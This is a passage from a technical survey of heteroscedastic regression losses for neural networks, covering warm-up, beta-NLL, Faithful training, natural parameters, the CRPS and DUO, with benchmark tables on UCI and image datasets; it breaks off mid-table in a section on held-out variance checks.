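The deeper valley, at a mean of 5, is also worse by squared error, with an RMSE of 2.15 compared with 1.54 at a mean of 3.5. A single mean cannot fit both groups well, and minimizing the Gaussian loss favors the less noisy one. Seitzer and colleagues point out that squared error and the Gaussian loss have the same best mean function, but a network that cannot represent it everywhere will use its capacity differently under each loss. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the high-variance examples are outliers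 or merely difficult.

### Warm-up and separate penalties

Nix and Weigend's first phase, which trains the mean with a constant variance, is now called a warm-up. It stops any region from falling behind because of its variance. In the two-group example, a warm-up takes the mean to 3.5, just past the ridge on the side of the deeper valley. Once the variances can change, the second group's variance becomes the smaller of the two and the mean moves to 5. With other numbers, the warmed-up mean could land on the wrong side of the ridge. On the sine curve, a warm-up let the network of Sluijterman and colleagues learn the mean well, though its variance overfitted slightly.

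Their other remedy is to use separate weight penalties for the mean and the variance. A strong penalty on the variance keeps it smooth, so it cannot easily rise over one badly fitted patch. They tested this without a warm-up on targets with mean x² and standard deviation 0.1 + 0.2x², keeping the mean's penalty fixed. With the strongest variance penalty, the network could not learn how the noise varied. With a weaker one, it learned both functions. When they weakened the penalty further, the network raised the variance on the right-hand side instead of learning the curve there, and with no variance penalty it failed to learn the mean at all. With separate penalties, the network also solved the sine problem without a warm-up, which it never did with a shared penalty.

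Sluijterman and colleagues then compared the remedies on seven regression datasets from the public UCI repository. They split each dataset into ten parts (five for the two largest), held out each part in turn, and averaged the results. Within each training set, they used a second ten-way split to choose the penalties from four values between 0.00001 and 0.01, keeping those with the highest held-out log-likelihood. The mean and the variance had separate networks, with 40 and 20 units in their hidden layers, and each stage of training lasted 1,000 passes through the data. A warmed-up network therefore trained for twice as long, although they found 1,000 passes enough for every network to converge.

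The table gives the RMSE on held-out data. In the last column, the mean's weights stay frozen after the warm-up, so the mean has in effect learned from squared error alone.

| Dataset | No warm-up, one penalty | No warm-up, separate penalties | Warm-up, one penalty | Warm-up, separate penalties | Mean frozen after warm-up, separate penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 8.87 | 3.31 | 1.00 | 0.917 | 0.705 |
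| Energy | 2.20 | 0.468 | 0.850 | 0.507 | 0.604 |
| Concrete | 6.41 | 6.57 | 5.93 | 5.83 | 5.54 |
| Boston housing | 3.56 | 3.56 | 3.84 | 3.84 | 3.75 |
| Red wine quality | 0.653 | 0.650 | 0.641 | 0.647 | 0.638 |
| Kin8nm | 0.0717 | 0.0706 | 0.0771 | 0.0757 | 0.0701 |
| Protein | 4.55 | 4.54 | 4.47 | 4.42 | 4.49 |

The gains are large on two datasets. On the yacht data, a warm-up alone cut the RMSE from 8.87 to 1.00. On the energy data, separate penalties alone cut it from 2.20 to 0.468. On the other datasets the differences are small, and on Kin8nm the warm-up made the mean slightly worse. The variance penalty selected in the search was typically equal to the mean penalty or about ten times larger, and never smaller. Sluijterman and colleagues recommend a variance penalty ten times the mean penalty when a search isn't feasible.

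Training the mean and variance jointly after the warm-up did not clearly beat freezing the mean. Joint training did better on the energy and protein data but worse on the yacht, concrete and Kin8nm data. If inverse-variance weighting improved the mean, as Nix and Weigend expected, the effect was too small or too irregular to show up here.

### When the weighting helps

The theoretical case for the weighting is nevertheless strong. By the Gauss-Markov theorem, least squares has the smallest variance of all unbiased linear estimators when the errors of a linear model are uncorrelated and equally large. If the errors differ in size and we know their standard deviations, we can divide each equation by its own standard deviation, which makes the errors equally large so that the theorem applies. Least squares on the rescaled data is the same as inverse-variance weighting, so the weighted fit is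 at least as precise as the unweighted one.

Suppose journey time is proportional to distance, and we estimate the minutes per kilometre from 50 trips of 10 km and 50 trips of 30 km. The noise has a standard deviation of 2 minutes on the short trips and 10 on the long ones. The estimate has a standard error of 0.043 with ordinary least squares and 0.024 with the weighted fit. Least squares would need about three times as many trips to match the weighted fit. As with the two instruments, swapping the standard deviations by mistake is worse than not weighting at all, and gives a standard error of 0.047.

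Sluijterman and colleagues cite a similar result for large samples, where maximum likelihood is as precise as any consistent estimator can be. Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Uncertainty*, reach the same conclusion for time series that switch between calm and volatile periods. In their simplified analysis, squared error is unbiased but inefficient, provided the variances are known or their estimates converge to the truth. A network early in training does not meet that condition. Sluijterman and colleagues write that when the mean is bad, training concentrates on regions of high accuracy instead of regions of low noise.

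In some experiments, learning a variance improves the mean. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (Bahl, Elmer and colleagues, 2025) trains networks to replace computationally intensive calculations of how particles scatter. It describes the same loop as Seitzer and colleagues, but in its tests the plain Gaussian loss gave a more accurate mean than squared error, both on noise-free targets and on targets with 5% noise everywhere. The Gauss-Markov argument cannot explain the noise-free result, because without noise every residual is the network's own misfit.

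Cataldo (2026), in *Halo*, gave three existing forecasting networks an output for the spread and tested them on prices in five electricity markets. The forecasts improved in 28 of 30 comparisons, and the average squared error fell by 2.6% to 16.5%, depending on the network. One network's average squared error fell by 3% even with its original settings, so the improvement did not depend on retuning.

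These results support weighting in general more than they support the plain Gaussian loss. For two of the networks, Cataldo used beta-NLL, a modified loss that in this setting divides each residual by the standard deviation instead of the variance. The third network, which had the largest gain, used a Laplace distribution. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

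Cataldo contrasts these gains with the findings of Stirn and colleagues, whose four networks predicted the mean less well once they also had to learn a variance. Cataldo suggests that electricity prices have calm and turbulent periods that a spread output can learn, and that the earlier data lacked such periods. This explanation fits the theory, though neither study tested it directly.

### How common the stall is

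Seitzer and colleagues found that a network trained on squared error had the best RMSE, or one statistically indistinguishable from it, on all 12 UCI datasets they tried. A network trained on the plain Gaussian loss did so on only five. Its RMSE was 2.25 on the energy data, against 0.92 for the squared-error network, 13.9 against 12.5 on the superconductor data, and 4.49 against 4.28 on the protein data.

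In March 2026, Jordahn and colleagues mostly did not see the problem when they trained larger networks on ten properties of molecules, on photographs labelled with the person's age, and on two tables of numerical data. For every loss, they kept the version of the network whose mean had the lowest error on held-out data. Compared with squared error, the plain Gaussian loss gave a lower average absolute error on six of the 13 targets, the same error on two and a higher one on five. The clearest increases were 4% to 7%, on four related energies of the molecules, and no result resembled the failure on the sine curve.

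Jordahn and colleagues suspect that the stall in earlier studies came from using the held-out Gaussian loss to decide when to stop training or which settings to choose. This is plausible, because variance collapse can raise the held-out loss while the mean is still improving. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would then end training before the model has finished learning the mean, which would look like a failure to learn it.

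The hypothesis fits part of the evidence. Sluijterman and colleagues trained for a fixed time but chose their penalties by held-out log-likelihood, which can be insensitive to a bad mean. On the yacht data, their worst network had an RMSE nearly nine times that of the warmed-up network, but its log-likelihood was only modestly lower (−0.60 against −0.25). The hypothesis does not fit the sine test, which had no stopping rule and where the error of the mean remained high through 10 million updates.

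Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, provide evidence that longer training is not a general cure. For each of nine training-set sizes between 10 and 2,000, they trained networks on 50 random samples and recorded how much the continuous ranked probability score varied between runs. On Kin8nm, with the Gaussian loss, this variation peaked at 500 examples, when it should have shrunk steadily as the data grew. At that size, a single run had only a 14% chance of scoring within 10% of the average. Training four times as long, or restarting up to ten times, only partly removed the irregularity, whereas beta-NLL largely removed it. However, the networks had just two hidden layers of 64 units. The score also combines errors in the mean with errors in the spread, so the experiment cannot show whether a stalled mean caused the irregularity.

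Other problems show no stall. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) is about networks that infer the unknown parameters of a simulation from its output. On one test problem, the mean's error barely changed when the Gaussian loss was replaced with either of two losses designed to protect the mean.

### What would reconcile the findings

The studies differ in network size, data and selection rule, so their results alone can't separate the causes. These choices matter a lot. On the yacht data, with the same plain loss, Sluijterman and colleagues got an RMSE of 8.87 and Seitzer and colleagues got 1.22.

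The most likely common factor is whether the mean learns faster than the variance early in training. Small networks with random starting weights have nearly linear features, which Seitzer and colleagues linked to the stall. The age-prediction network of Jordahn and colleagues had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it began with varied features. If a network can quickly reduce its residuals everywhere, no region keeps large errors that the network can fit as noise. This would explain why failures are severe in small networks and differences are only a few per cent in large ones, but it remains a conjecture.

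An experiment could test whether the stopping rule causes the gap in the mean's error. It would train the same network on squared error, the matched baseline that Stirn and colleagues recommend, and on the Gaussian loss. It would track the mean's held-out error throughout training and compare the two networks both where the held-out Gaussian loss is lowest and where the mean's error is lowest. If the gap appeared only at the first point, the stopping rule would explain it. Repeating the comparison with small and large networks, with and without pretraining, and over many random starts would show how much the features matter.

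One way to check a single trained network is to hold the variance constant, continue training the mean, and measure the mean's error on held-out data in the regions where the network had predicted high variance. If the error falls, the mean had stalled there, and the high variance included error that more training could remove. If it doesn't fall, the cause may be noise, too little data or too small a network, and this check cannot tell them apart.

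## Losses that change how the variance weights the data

Unlike a warm-up or separate penalties, some methods change the Gaussian loss or the network's outputs so that examples with a low predicted variance no longer dominate the fit of the mean. Three of them, beta-NLL, Faithful training and natural parameters, are now common baselines. *CAAL* (2026), a paper on choosing which atmospheric data to label, compares against all three. The continuous ranked probability score is older than these three and replaces the likelihood.

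### Beta-NLL

Seitzer and colleagues multiply each example's Gaussian loss by its predicted variance raised to a power β between 0 and 1:

loss = stop(v^β) × [½ ln v + r²/(2v)].

Here "stop" is a stop-gradient, which means that the program treats v^β as a constant when it computes gradients. The gradients are

∂loss/∂m = −r / v^(1−β)

∂loss/∂v = (v − r²) / (2v^(2−β)).

With β = 0 the loss is the ordinary Gaussian loss. With β = 1 the variance cancels out of the gradient for the mean, which is then the same as under squared error. With β = 0.5 each residual in that gradient is divided by the standard deviation.

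Suppose one example has a residual and a predicted standard deviation of 0.1, and another has a residual and a predicted standard deviation of 1. Both variances match their squared residuals. The pull on the mean, meaning the size of its gradient, is:

| β | Residual and deviation both 0.1 | Residual and deviation both 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

In the sine example of the last section, a small change in the weights raised the ordinary Gaussian loss even though it improved a badly fitted prediction and only slightly worsened a well-fitted one. With β = 0.5, the squared-error part of the loss falls by 0.010 for the first example and rises by 0.005 for the second, so training would make the change. If the network has fitted half of the inputs, the other half supplies about one effective example in 29, compared with one in 800 under the ordinary Gaussian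 loss.

The stop-gradient is essential because it makes the weight a constant factor on the gradients at each input, so they still average to zero at the true mean and variance. Without it, the loss at β = 1 would be ½ v ln v + r²/2, which is lowest at v ≈ 0.37 whatever the residual is.

However, for β above 0 these updates are not the gradient of any function. If they were, the gradient for m would change with v at the same rate as the gradient for v changes with m. The two rates are r(1 − β)/v^(2−β) and r/v^(2−β), which are equal only when β = 0 or the residual is zero. The loss printed during training therefore doesn't measure progress, and Seitzer and colleagues advise monitoring the ordinary Gaussian loss and the RMSE instead.

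### What beta-NLL gains and loses

On the sine curve, networks trained with β = 0.5 or β = 1 fitted the mean across the network sizes and learning rates where the ordinary loss mostly failed. The next table gives some of Seitzer and colleagues' other results on held-out data. The first three rows come from the UCI datasets and the last two from the simulated robot tasks.

| Measure | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 | β = 1 | Squared error |
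|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, RMSE | 2.25 | 1.81 | 1.12 | 1.31 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| Energy, log-likelihood | −3.22 | −2.82 | −2.41 | −2.80 | −3.37 | none |
| Yacht, RMSE | 1.22 | 1.73 | 2.35 | 1.97 | 2.08 | 0.78 |
| ObjectSlide, RMSE | 0.0192 | 0.0107 | 0.0064 | 0.0087 | 0.0074 | 0.0068 |
| Fetch-PickAndPlace, RMSE | 0.00163 | 0.00102 | 0.00096 | 0.00098 | 0.00102 | 0.00103 |

On the energy data, β = 0.5 halved the error of the ordinary loss, but the error was still higher than with squared error. On the two robot tasks it did slightly better than squared error, though on ObjectSlide the difference is within the scatter between runs. The ordinary loss was also sensitive to the training settings on these tasks, while beta-NLL gave good results over a wide range of them. On the yacht data, every positive β gave a higher error than the ordinary loss, but the scatter is large (a standard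 deviation of 1.44 at β = 0.5), so part of the increase could be chance.

Zhan and colleagues' scores show more clearly that beta-NLL makes training more stable. A score of 1 means that the variation between runs shrinks in a perfectly regular way as the training set grows. On Kin8nm, the score was 0.16 for the ordinary loss, 0.58 with the best of ten restarts and 0.95 for beta-NLL with β = 0.5. On two other datasets, beta-NLL raised the score from 0.83 to 0.99 and from 0.53 to 0.98.

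The predicted mean improves, but the predicted variance gets worse. On the energy data, an RMSE of 1.12 with a constant standard deviation of the same size would give a log-likelihood of −1.53, well above the −2.41 that the network reached at β = 0.5. In predicting depth from photographs, β = 0.5 lowered the RMSE from 0.385 to 0.379 but also lowered the log-likelihood from −4.52 to −7.50. On images of clothing, the RMSE fell from 0.170 to 0.125 and the log-likelihood fell from 1,940 to 1,639.

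One likely reason is that the factor v^β also shrinks the gradient for the variance. Suppose the residual is 0.1 and the network predicts a standard deviation of 0.001. The gradient for the log-variance is about −5,000 under the ordinary loss, −5 with β = 0.5 and −0.005 with β = 1, so an overconfident prediction gets a much weaker correction. The relative size of these gradients matters even when an optimiser rescales them. On a dataset about carbon nanotubes, Stirn and colleagues measured an average log-likelihood of 3.89 with the ordinary loss, −30.8 with β = 0.5 and −97,600 with β = 1, although the three RMSEs were almost equal. A few held-out examples with tiny predicted variances can produce averages this low.

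Beta-NLL also does not remove the cause of variance collapse, which is that the variance is fitted to residuals on the same examples that trained the mean. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* tested β = 1 on a problem where the ordinary loss gave overconfident predictions. Beta-NLL raised the log-likelihood by about 0.9, but the predictions were still overconfident. Using residuals from held-out examples raised the log-likelihood by more than ten times as much.

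Beta-NLL adds only one multiplication per example, but it requires choosing a value for beta. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting at 0.5.

### Faithful training

With β = 1, the mean output gets the same gradient as under squared error, but in a network with a shared trunk, the variance head's gradients still affect the mean. Stirn and colleagues remove this influence too. They call a mean-variance network faithful if its mean is at least as accurate as that of a mean-only network, which is the same network without the parts used only for the variance.

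Their method uses squared error for the mean and the Gaussian loss for the variance, with two stop-gradients between them:

```
h = trunk(x)
m = mean_head(h)
s = variance_head(stop_gradient(h))   # log-variance
r = y - m
q = stop_gradient(r)
loss = average(0.5*r*r + 0.5*(s + q*q*exp(-s)))
```

The variance head uses the trunk's features and the residuals, but its gradient does not flow back through either. The trunk and the mean head therefore get exactly the gradients of squared error. If the faithful network and the mean-only network start with the same trunk and mean-head weights and train on the same batches, their updates to those weights are identical, so they predict exactly the same means at every step of training.

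The equality in this argument can fail in practice. Some training programs limit the total length of the gradient over all weights, so a large variance gradient would also shorten the mean's update. The equality also fails if the two networks stop training at different times, for example because one stops where its held-out Gaussian loss is lowest.

Training the mean first and then freezing it would also be faithful. Stirn and colleagues prefer a single stage because it avoids having to judge when the mean has converged and lets the variance head use the trunk's features. Their method also saves some computation because the mean's gradient no longer needs the inverse of the covariance matrix.

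### How well the faithful variances fit

Stirn and colleagues compared the losses on eleven UCI datasets with standardised targets, using a network with two shared hidden layers. To calculate calibration error, they divided each predicted distribution into bins and summed the squared differences between the expected and observed shares of targets in each bin. The table shows five of the datasets.

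| Dataset | RMSE, ordinary loss | RMSE, Faithful | Calibration error, ordinary loss | Calibration error, Faithful | Log-likelihood, ordinary loss | Log-likelihood, Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval | 0.533 | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 3.23 | 6.63 |
| Yacht | 0.657 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.017 | −0.77 | 1.33 |
| Superconductor | 0.388 | 0.326 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −10.0 | −0.29 |
| Concrete | 0.315 | 0.265 | 0.006 | 0.028 | −2.24 | −2.81 |
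| Boston housing | 0.374 | 0.304 | 0.010 | 0.030 | −2.04 | −17.4 |

By their count, faithful training had the best calibration, or was statistically tied for it, on eight of the eleven datasets. The count excludes any network whose mean was significantly worse than the mean-only network's. That rule makes sense if an accurate mean matters most, but it removes the ordinary loss from the comparison on the Boston and concrete data, where the ordinary loss had a calibration error three to five times smaller than faithful training's. On the Boston data, the faithful network's log-likelihood of −17.4 was far worse than the −0.97 from a constant standard deviation of 1. A network that weights every example equally when fitting the mean can still memorise the training data, and the variance head then learns from residuals that are too small.

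The method did better when the network reconstructed images of digits and clothing. It had the lowest RMSE and the best calibration on clean and noisy versions of both datasets, again among networks with an unharmed mean. Stirn and colleagues also used the noisy versions to separate noise from misfit. They added noise to a rectangular patch of each image, with the patch rotated according to the image's class, and trained one network on clean images and another on noisy ones. The first network's variance contains only misfit because its targets have no noise, while the second's contains both misfit and noise. Subtracting the first variance from the second therefore estimates the noise, and the result recovered the rotated patches. This works only if both networks misfit the images to the same degree.

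### What the mean gives up, and what the trunk forgets

Faithful training gives the same mean as a mean-only network, so it can't give a better one. Stirn and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In one of their datasets, where the task was to predict how strongly the gene-silencing system CRISPR-Cas13 acts on different target sequences, the RMSE was 0.279 with Faithful training and 0.272 with β = 0.5. Faithful training would also rule out the gains in forecasting that Cataldo obtained by letting the spread weight the data.

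The stop-gradient into the trunk also has a drawback, because training no longer encourages the trunk to keep information that only the variance needs. Immer, Palumbo and colleagues tested this in *Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks* (2023). They rotated images of handwritten digits by angles between −90 and 90 degrees and trained networks to predict the angle. The targets carried Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 11c + 1 degrees, where c is the digit, so it ranged from 1 degree for a zero to 100 for a nine. A network can therefore predict the mean from the angle alone, but it must also recognize the digit to predict the variance.

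After training, they fitted a linear classifier to the last layer's features to measure how much those features revealed about the digit. The accuracies were:

| Training method | Accuracy in recognising the digit |
|---|---|
| Constant noise | 52.2% |
| Faithful | 51.3% |
| Beta-NLL, β = 1 | 69.3% |
| Beta-NLL, β = 0.5 | 71.6% |
| Natural parameters with automatic weight penalties | 76.8% |

The faithful network retained no more about the digit than a network that did not model the varying noise. Widening the shared trunk helps only partly. In a smaller test, Immer and colleagues varied the number of shared features from 1 to 128, using targets equal to sin(x₁) plus noise whose size depended on a separate input x₂. Networks with more features kept information about x₂ more often, but this seemed to depend on their random starting weights. On average, their results fell between those of a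 constant-noise network and one with natural parameters.

### Natural parameters

Immer and colleagues keep the Gaussian likelihood but have the network predict its natural parameters, η₁ = m/v and η₂ = −1/(2v). The mean and variance are then m = −η₁/(2η₂) and v = −1/(2η₂). Earlier work on Gaussian processes had used the same parameters because they make the loss convex.

The ordinary loss is never jointly convex in the mean and variance for a single example. Its second derivatives are 1/v for the mean, r²/v³ − 1/(2v²) for the variance, and r/v² for the pair. A function of two variables can be convex only where the determinant of these second derivatives is at least zero. Here the determinant is

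(1/v) × (r²/v³ − 1/(2v²)) − r²/v⁴ = −1/(2v³),

which is negative for every mean, variance and target.

Now write p for the precision 1/v, so that η₂ = −p/2. Up to a constant, the loss for a target y is

−½ ln p + η₁²/(2p) + ½ p y² − η₁y.

The terms containing the target are linear in η₁ and p, so they don't affect the second derivatives of the loss. These are 1/p for η₁, 1/(2p²) + η₁²/p³ for p, and −η₁/p² for the mixed derivative. The determinant of the Hessian is 1/(2p³). Both this and 1/p are always positive, so for any target the loss is jointly convex in η₁ and p, and also in η₁ and η₂.

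The contrast is weaker when the same input has many targets. If those targets have variance S and the predicted variance is v, the Hessian of the average ordinary loss has determinant (S − v/2)/v⁴. The average loss is therefore convex where v < 2S, a region that includes the minimum. The single-example result matters most when each input occurs only once, as it usually does in practice.

This convexity does not carry over to neural networks. In *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models*, Immer, Schultheiss and colleagues (2023) prove that the log-likelihood is jointly concave when both natural parameters are weighted sums of fixed features, with positive features and weights for the precision. They add that this guarantee is lost when a network learns the features. Even the usual way of keeping the precision positive, in which the network outputs a and sets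 p = exp(a), breaks convexity. The determinant of the Hessian in η₁ and a is then ½(y² − m²), which is negative whenever the predicted mean is further from zero than the target.

### What the new outputs do to the gradients

The gradients with respect to the natural parameters are

∂loss/∂η₁ = m − y

∂loss/∂η₂ = v + m² − y².

Neither gradient divides by the variance, and the gradient for η₁ is the same as the gradient for the mean under squared error. Bahl and colleagues, who tried natural parameters in their particle-physics networks, conclude that this avoids giving too much weight to low-variance examples. Immer and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the gradients don't directly show how the mean and variance move. Since m = vη₁, a step in η₁ with η₂ held fixed moves the mean by v times as much. A gradient step therefore moves the mean in proportion to 0.001 for the example with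 a residual and standard deviation of 0.1, and in proportion to 1 for the example where both equal 1, which reverses the imbalance of the ordinary loss instead of removing it.

The gradient for η₂ also depends on where zero lies on the target scale. With a predicted mean of 0, a target of 1 and a variance of 1, the gradient is zero. Adding 99 to both the mean and the target leaves the residual unchanged but makes the gradient −198. Networks with natural parameters therefore need standardised targets more than other networks do.

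Immer and colleagues tested the new outputs together with a method that uses the Laplace approximation (explained in a later section) to set a separate weight penalty for each layer during training. Their results on rotated images allow a comparison of the new outputs and the penalty method. "Searched" means one weight penalty chosen on held-out data, and "automatic" means the layer-wise penalties. The error is the RMSE of the predicted angle in degrees.

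| Loss and penalty | Digits, log-likelihood | Digits, error | Clothing, log-likelihood | Clothing, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, searched | −5.56 | 19.0 | −5.37 | 20.1 |
| Beta-NLL (β = 0.5), searched | −5.36 | 20.7 | −5.47 | 23.5 |
| Faithful, searched | −5.56 | 21.1 | −5.78 | 51.8 |
| Natural parameters, searched | −5.42 | 19.2 | −5.44 | 24.3 |
| Ordinary, automatic | −5.31 | 18.2 | −5.35 | 18.3 |
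| Natural parameters, automatic | −5.32 | 19.1 | −5.35 | 18.1 |

With automatic penalties, the ordinary loss did as well as natural parameters. When the penalty was chosen by search, natural parameters did better on the digit images and worse on the clothing images. The penalties therefore account for most of the gain on these images, and the 76.8% in the digit-recognition test may come as much from the penalties as from the change of outputs.

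The faithful network's error of 51.8 degrees on clothing is about what a network gets by always predicting an angle of zero. Immer and colleagues attribute this failure to the restrictions on its variance function, but the training settings are a more plausible cause than the missing variance gradients. Stirn and colleagues proved that the faithful network's mean equals that of a squared-error network, so a squared-error network with the same penalty and learning rate should have failed in the same way.

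The evidence for natural parameters is stronger on small tabular datasets. Immer and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 50 units on eight UCI datasets. When the penalty was chosen by search for both losses, natural parameters gave a higher log-likelihood than the ordinary loss on five datasets, the same on two and a lower one on the yacht data. The largest gain was on the naval data, from 3.88 to 6.69.

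On the noise-free data of Bahl and colleagues, the ordinary Gaussian loss predicted the mean more accurately than squared error did, and the natural-parameter version predicted it less accurately. The natural-parameter version also predicted a much narrower range of variances. When Bahl and colleagues added 5% noise everywhere, the two versions performed alike. They suggest that natural parameters might help only if the noise differs across the data.

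They argue that the network's misfit spreads over both natural parameters, which makes training harder. A calculation supports this. Suppose the true mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.01. If an ordinary mean-variance network overestimates the precision by 10%, its predicted mean is unaffected. With natural parameters, the mean is the ratio η₁/p, where p is the precision, so the same error with a correct η₁ lowers the mean by 0.036, or 3.6 standard deviations. The smaller the noise, the more precisely the two outputs must agree. Natural parameters therefore make training more stable on noisy data but harder when the noise is very low.

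### The continuous ranked probability score

The preceding methods all keep the Gaussian likelihood in some form, and with it a loss that has no lower limit. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares whole distributions instead of densities. If F is the predicted cumulative distribution and y the observed value, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1[t ≥ y])² dt,

where 1[t ≥ y] is 0 below the observed value and 1 from there on. A good prediction has a cumulative curve that rises steeply close to y. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give an equivalent form: the average distance from a random draw to y, minus half the average distance between two random draws. Lower is better, and the score is in the units of the target.

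For a Gaussian with standard deviation d = √v, and with z = r/d, the integral has the closed form

CRPS = d × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. As d goes to zero with a fixed residual, 2Φ(z) − 1 goes to 1 or −1 and the other two terms vanish, so the score tends to |r|. A prediction with no spread at all is scored by its absolute error. If the residual is zero as well, the score is zero, which is its lowest possible value. The Gaussian loss goes to plus infinity in the first case and minus infinity in the second.

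The table repeats an earlier example, with a residual of 1:

| Predicted standard deviation | Gaussian loss | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.6 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 3.23 | 2.38 |

The Gaussian loss penalizes a standard deviation that is ten times too small more than one that is ten times too large, while the CRPS does the opposite.

The difference comes from the gradients. The gradient for the mean is −(2Φ(z) − 1), which *Loss-Based Variational Bayes Prediction* (2021) uses to train forecasts on this score. Its size never exceeds 1. For small z it is close to 0.8r/d, so the score weights residuals much as beta-NLL does at β = 0.5. For large z it levels off, as it does under absolute error. The gradient for the mean has size 0.68 in both of the examples used above, where the residual and deviation are both 0.1 or both 1. The gradient for d is 2φ(z) − 1/√π, which lies between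 −0.56 and 0.23, so no single example can produce a huge step.

The CRPS does not remove the incentive to collapse, because the score for an exactly fitted target is still lowest when the predicted standard deviation d is 0. But with a log-variance output, the gradient for such a target is 0.12d, which fades as d shrinks, so the variance falls ever more slowly. Under the Gaussian loss, the gradient stays at one half. The CRPS also penalizes collapse only lightly on new data. With a residual of 0.1, reducing d from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the CRPS only from 0.060 to 0.099, while the Gaussian loss rises from −0.88 to 4,994. Training on the CRPS therefore does little to discourage such overconfidence.

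### Which distribution the score prefers

A scoring rule is proper if no prediction has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other prediction does worse. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) lists the logarithmic score, which is the Gaussian loss when the prediction is Gaussian, and the CRPS as strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery show that the sum of the squared error and the predicted variance is not proper, because a forecaster does best by predicting a single point. This expected loss made the variance collapse in the robot model described earlier.

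Strict propriety guarantees that a loss recovers the true distribution only if the network can express that distribution. When the noise is not Gaussian, minimizing the Gaussian loss still gives the right mean and variance, but minimizing the CRPS does not. Suppose delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 10 minutes. The Gaussian with the lowest expected CRPS has a mean of about 8.5 minutes and a standard deviation of about 7.9. It lies closer to the bulk of the delays, but its mean is too low, which matters if someone adds up the predictions.

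The best-known objection to the CRPS is that its average depends mostly on the examples with large uncertainty, as Bolin and Wallin (2019) show in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*. They consider two observations whose true standard deviations are 0.1 and 1. If a model predicts twice the true standard deviation for both, its expected CRPS rises by 0.009 for the first and 0.09 for the second, whereas the expected Gaussian loss rises by 0.32 for each. A model that is much worse on the less noisy observation can therefore get a better average CRPS by being slightly better on the noisier one.

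Bolin and Wallin also give a case in which an overconfident forecaster gets a better average CRPS than a correct one. The true variance is 0.57 on seven days out of eight and 4 on the eighth. The overconfident forecaster always predicts the small variance, and the other always predicts the correct mixture of the two. The average CRPS is 0.54 for the overconfident forecaster and 0.55 for the other. The average logarithmic loss reverses the order, at 1.52 and 1.36.

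The scaled CRPS makes equal relative errors count equally. It divides the average distance to the target by the average distance between two draws from the predicted distribution, then adds half the logarithm of that second distance. As a training loss, it has the same problems as the Gaussian loss. In the example with residuals and deviations of 0.1 and 1, the gradients with respect to the mean have sizes 6.0 and 0.60, the same ratio as under the Gaussian loss, and the loss again has no lower limit when the network fits a target exactly. A loss that treats relative errors alike must have larger gradients on low-noise examples, so choosing between the CRPS and the scaled CRPS means deciding which examples should matter more.

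For one target, the CRPS takes little more computation than the Gaussian loss. For several correlated targets, its generalisation, the energy score, has no simple closed form for a Gaussian and usually has to be estimated from random samples. Seitzer et al., Stirn et al. and Immer et al. all left the CRPS out of their comparisons of training losses, so the evidence for choosing it over beta-NLL comes mainly from its formula.

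### Giving uncertain examples more weight

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, reverse the direction of the weighting. They study imbalanced regression, in which some target values are rare, such as photographs of very old people in a dataset for estimating age. Rare examples tend to have large residuals, so the Gaussian loss gives them high variances and little weight. The new loss for the mean is

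½ (1 + w(y) × stop(d)) × r²,

where d is the predicted standard deviation and w(y) is larger for rarer target values. The variance has a separate Gaussian loss, in which a stop-gradient holds the mean fixed. With w = 1, the example with a residual and deviation of 0.1 pulls on the mean with a strength of 0.11, and the example with both equal to 1 pulls with a strength of 2.

The full method, DUO, adds a third term that arranges the network's features so that examples with overlapping predicted distributions lie close together. The table gives the average absolute error on rare targets, those with fewer than 20 training examples in their range. The targets are age in years for the first two datasets and virus protein activity for the third. The rarity-weighted method, an older one, weights examples by how rare their targets are and predicts no variance.

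| Method | AgeDB | IMDB-WIKI | Virus proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 13.38 | 25.55 | 7.37 |
| Rarity weights alone | 11.49 | 22.76 | 4.36 |
| DUO without the feature term | 10.79 | 23.33 | 4.19 |
| Full DUO | 9.92 | 22.94 | 4.11 |

The new loss accounts for 75% to 97% of the gain over squared error, depending on the dataset. But rarity weights alone achieve nearly as much, and more on IMDB-WIKI, so the predicted deviation probably contributes less than w(y). Zhou and colleagues report that results on rare targets were consistently worse without the uncertainty weighting.

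The loss improves accuracy on rare targets but reduces it on common ones. On AgeDB, the error for common ages rose from 6.74 to 6.98 years. The weight also depends on the target, so the best prediction is no longer the conditional mean. If an input leads to targets of 20 and 40 equally often, but 40 is rarer overall and has three times the weight, the best prediction is 35 instead of 30. The variance head then learns the spread around this shifted value. Where large deviations come from noise rather than scarcity, the loss gives the most weight to the examples that carry the least information about the mean.

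## Checking, rescaling and fitting the variance on held-out data

The losses in the last section change how much each example counts, but the variance head still learns from training residuals, which are too small because the mean was fitted to the same examples. Residuals on held-out examples do not have this bias, so an analyst can use them to check the predicted variances, correct their scale, or train the variance head.

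### Four checks and what they miss

Suppose again that half of all trips are short, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and half are long, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. Four models predict every mean exactly and differ only in their predicted standard deviations. The table shows how they would perform on a very large held-out set.

| Predicted deviation, short and long trips | Average loss | Errors within one deviation | Errors within two deviations | Binned error | RMSE of the more certain half |
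|---|---|---|---|---|---|
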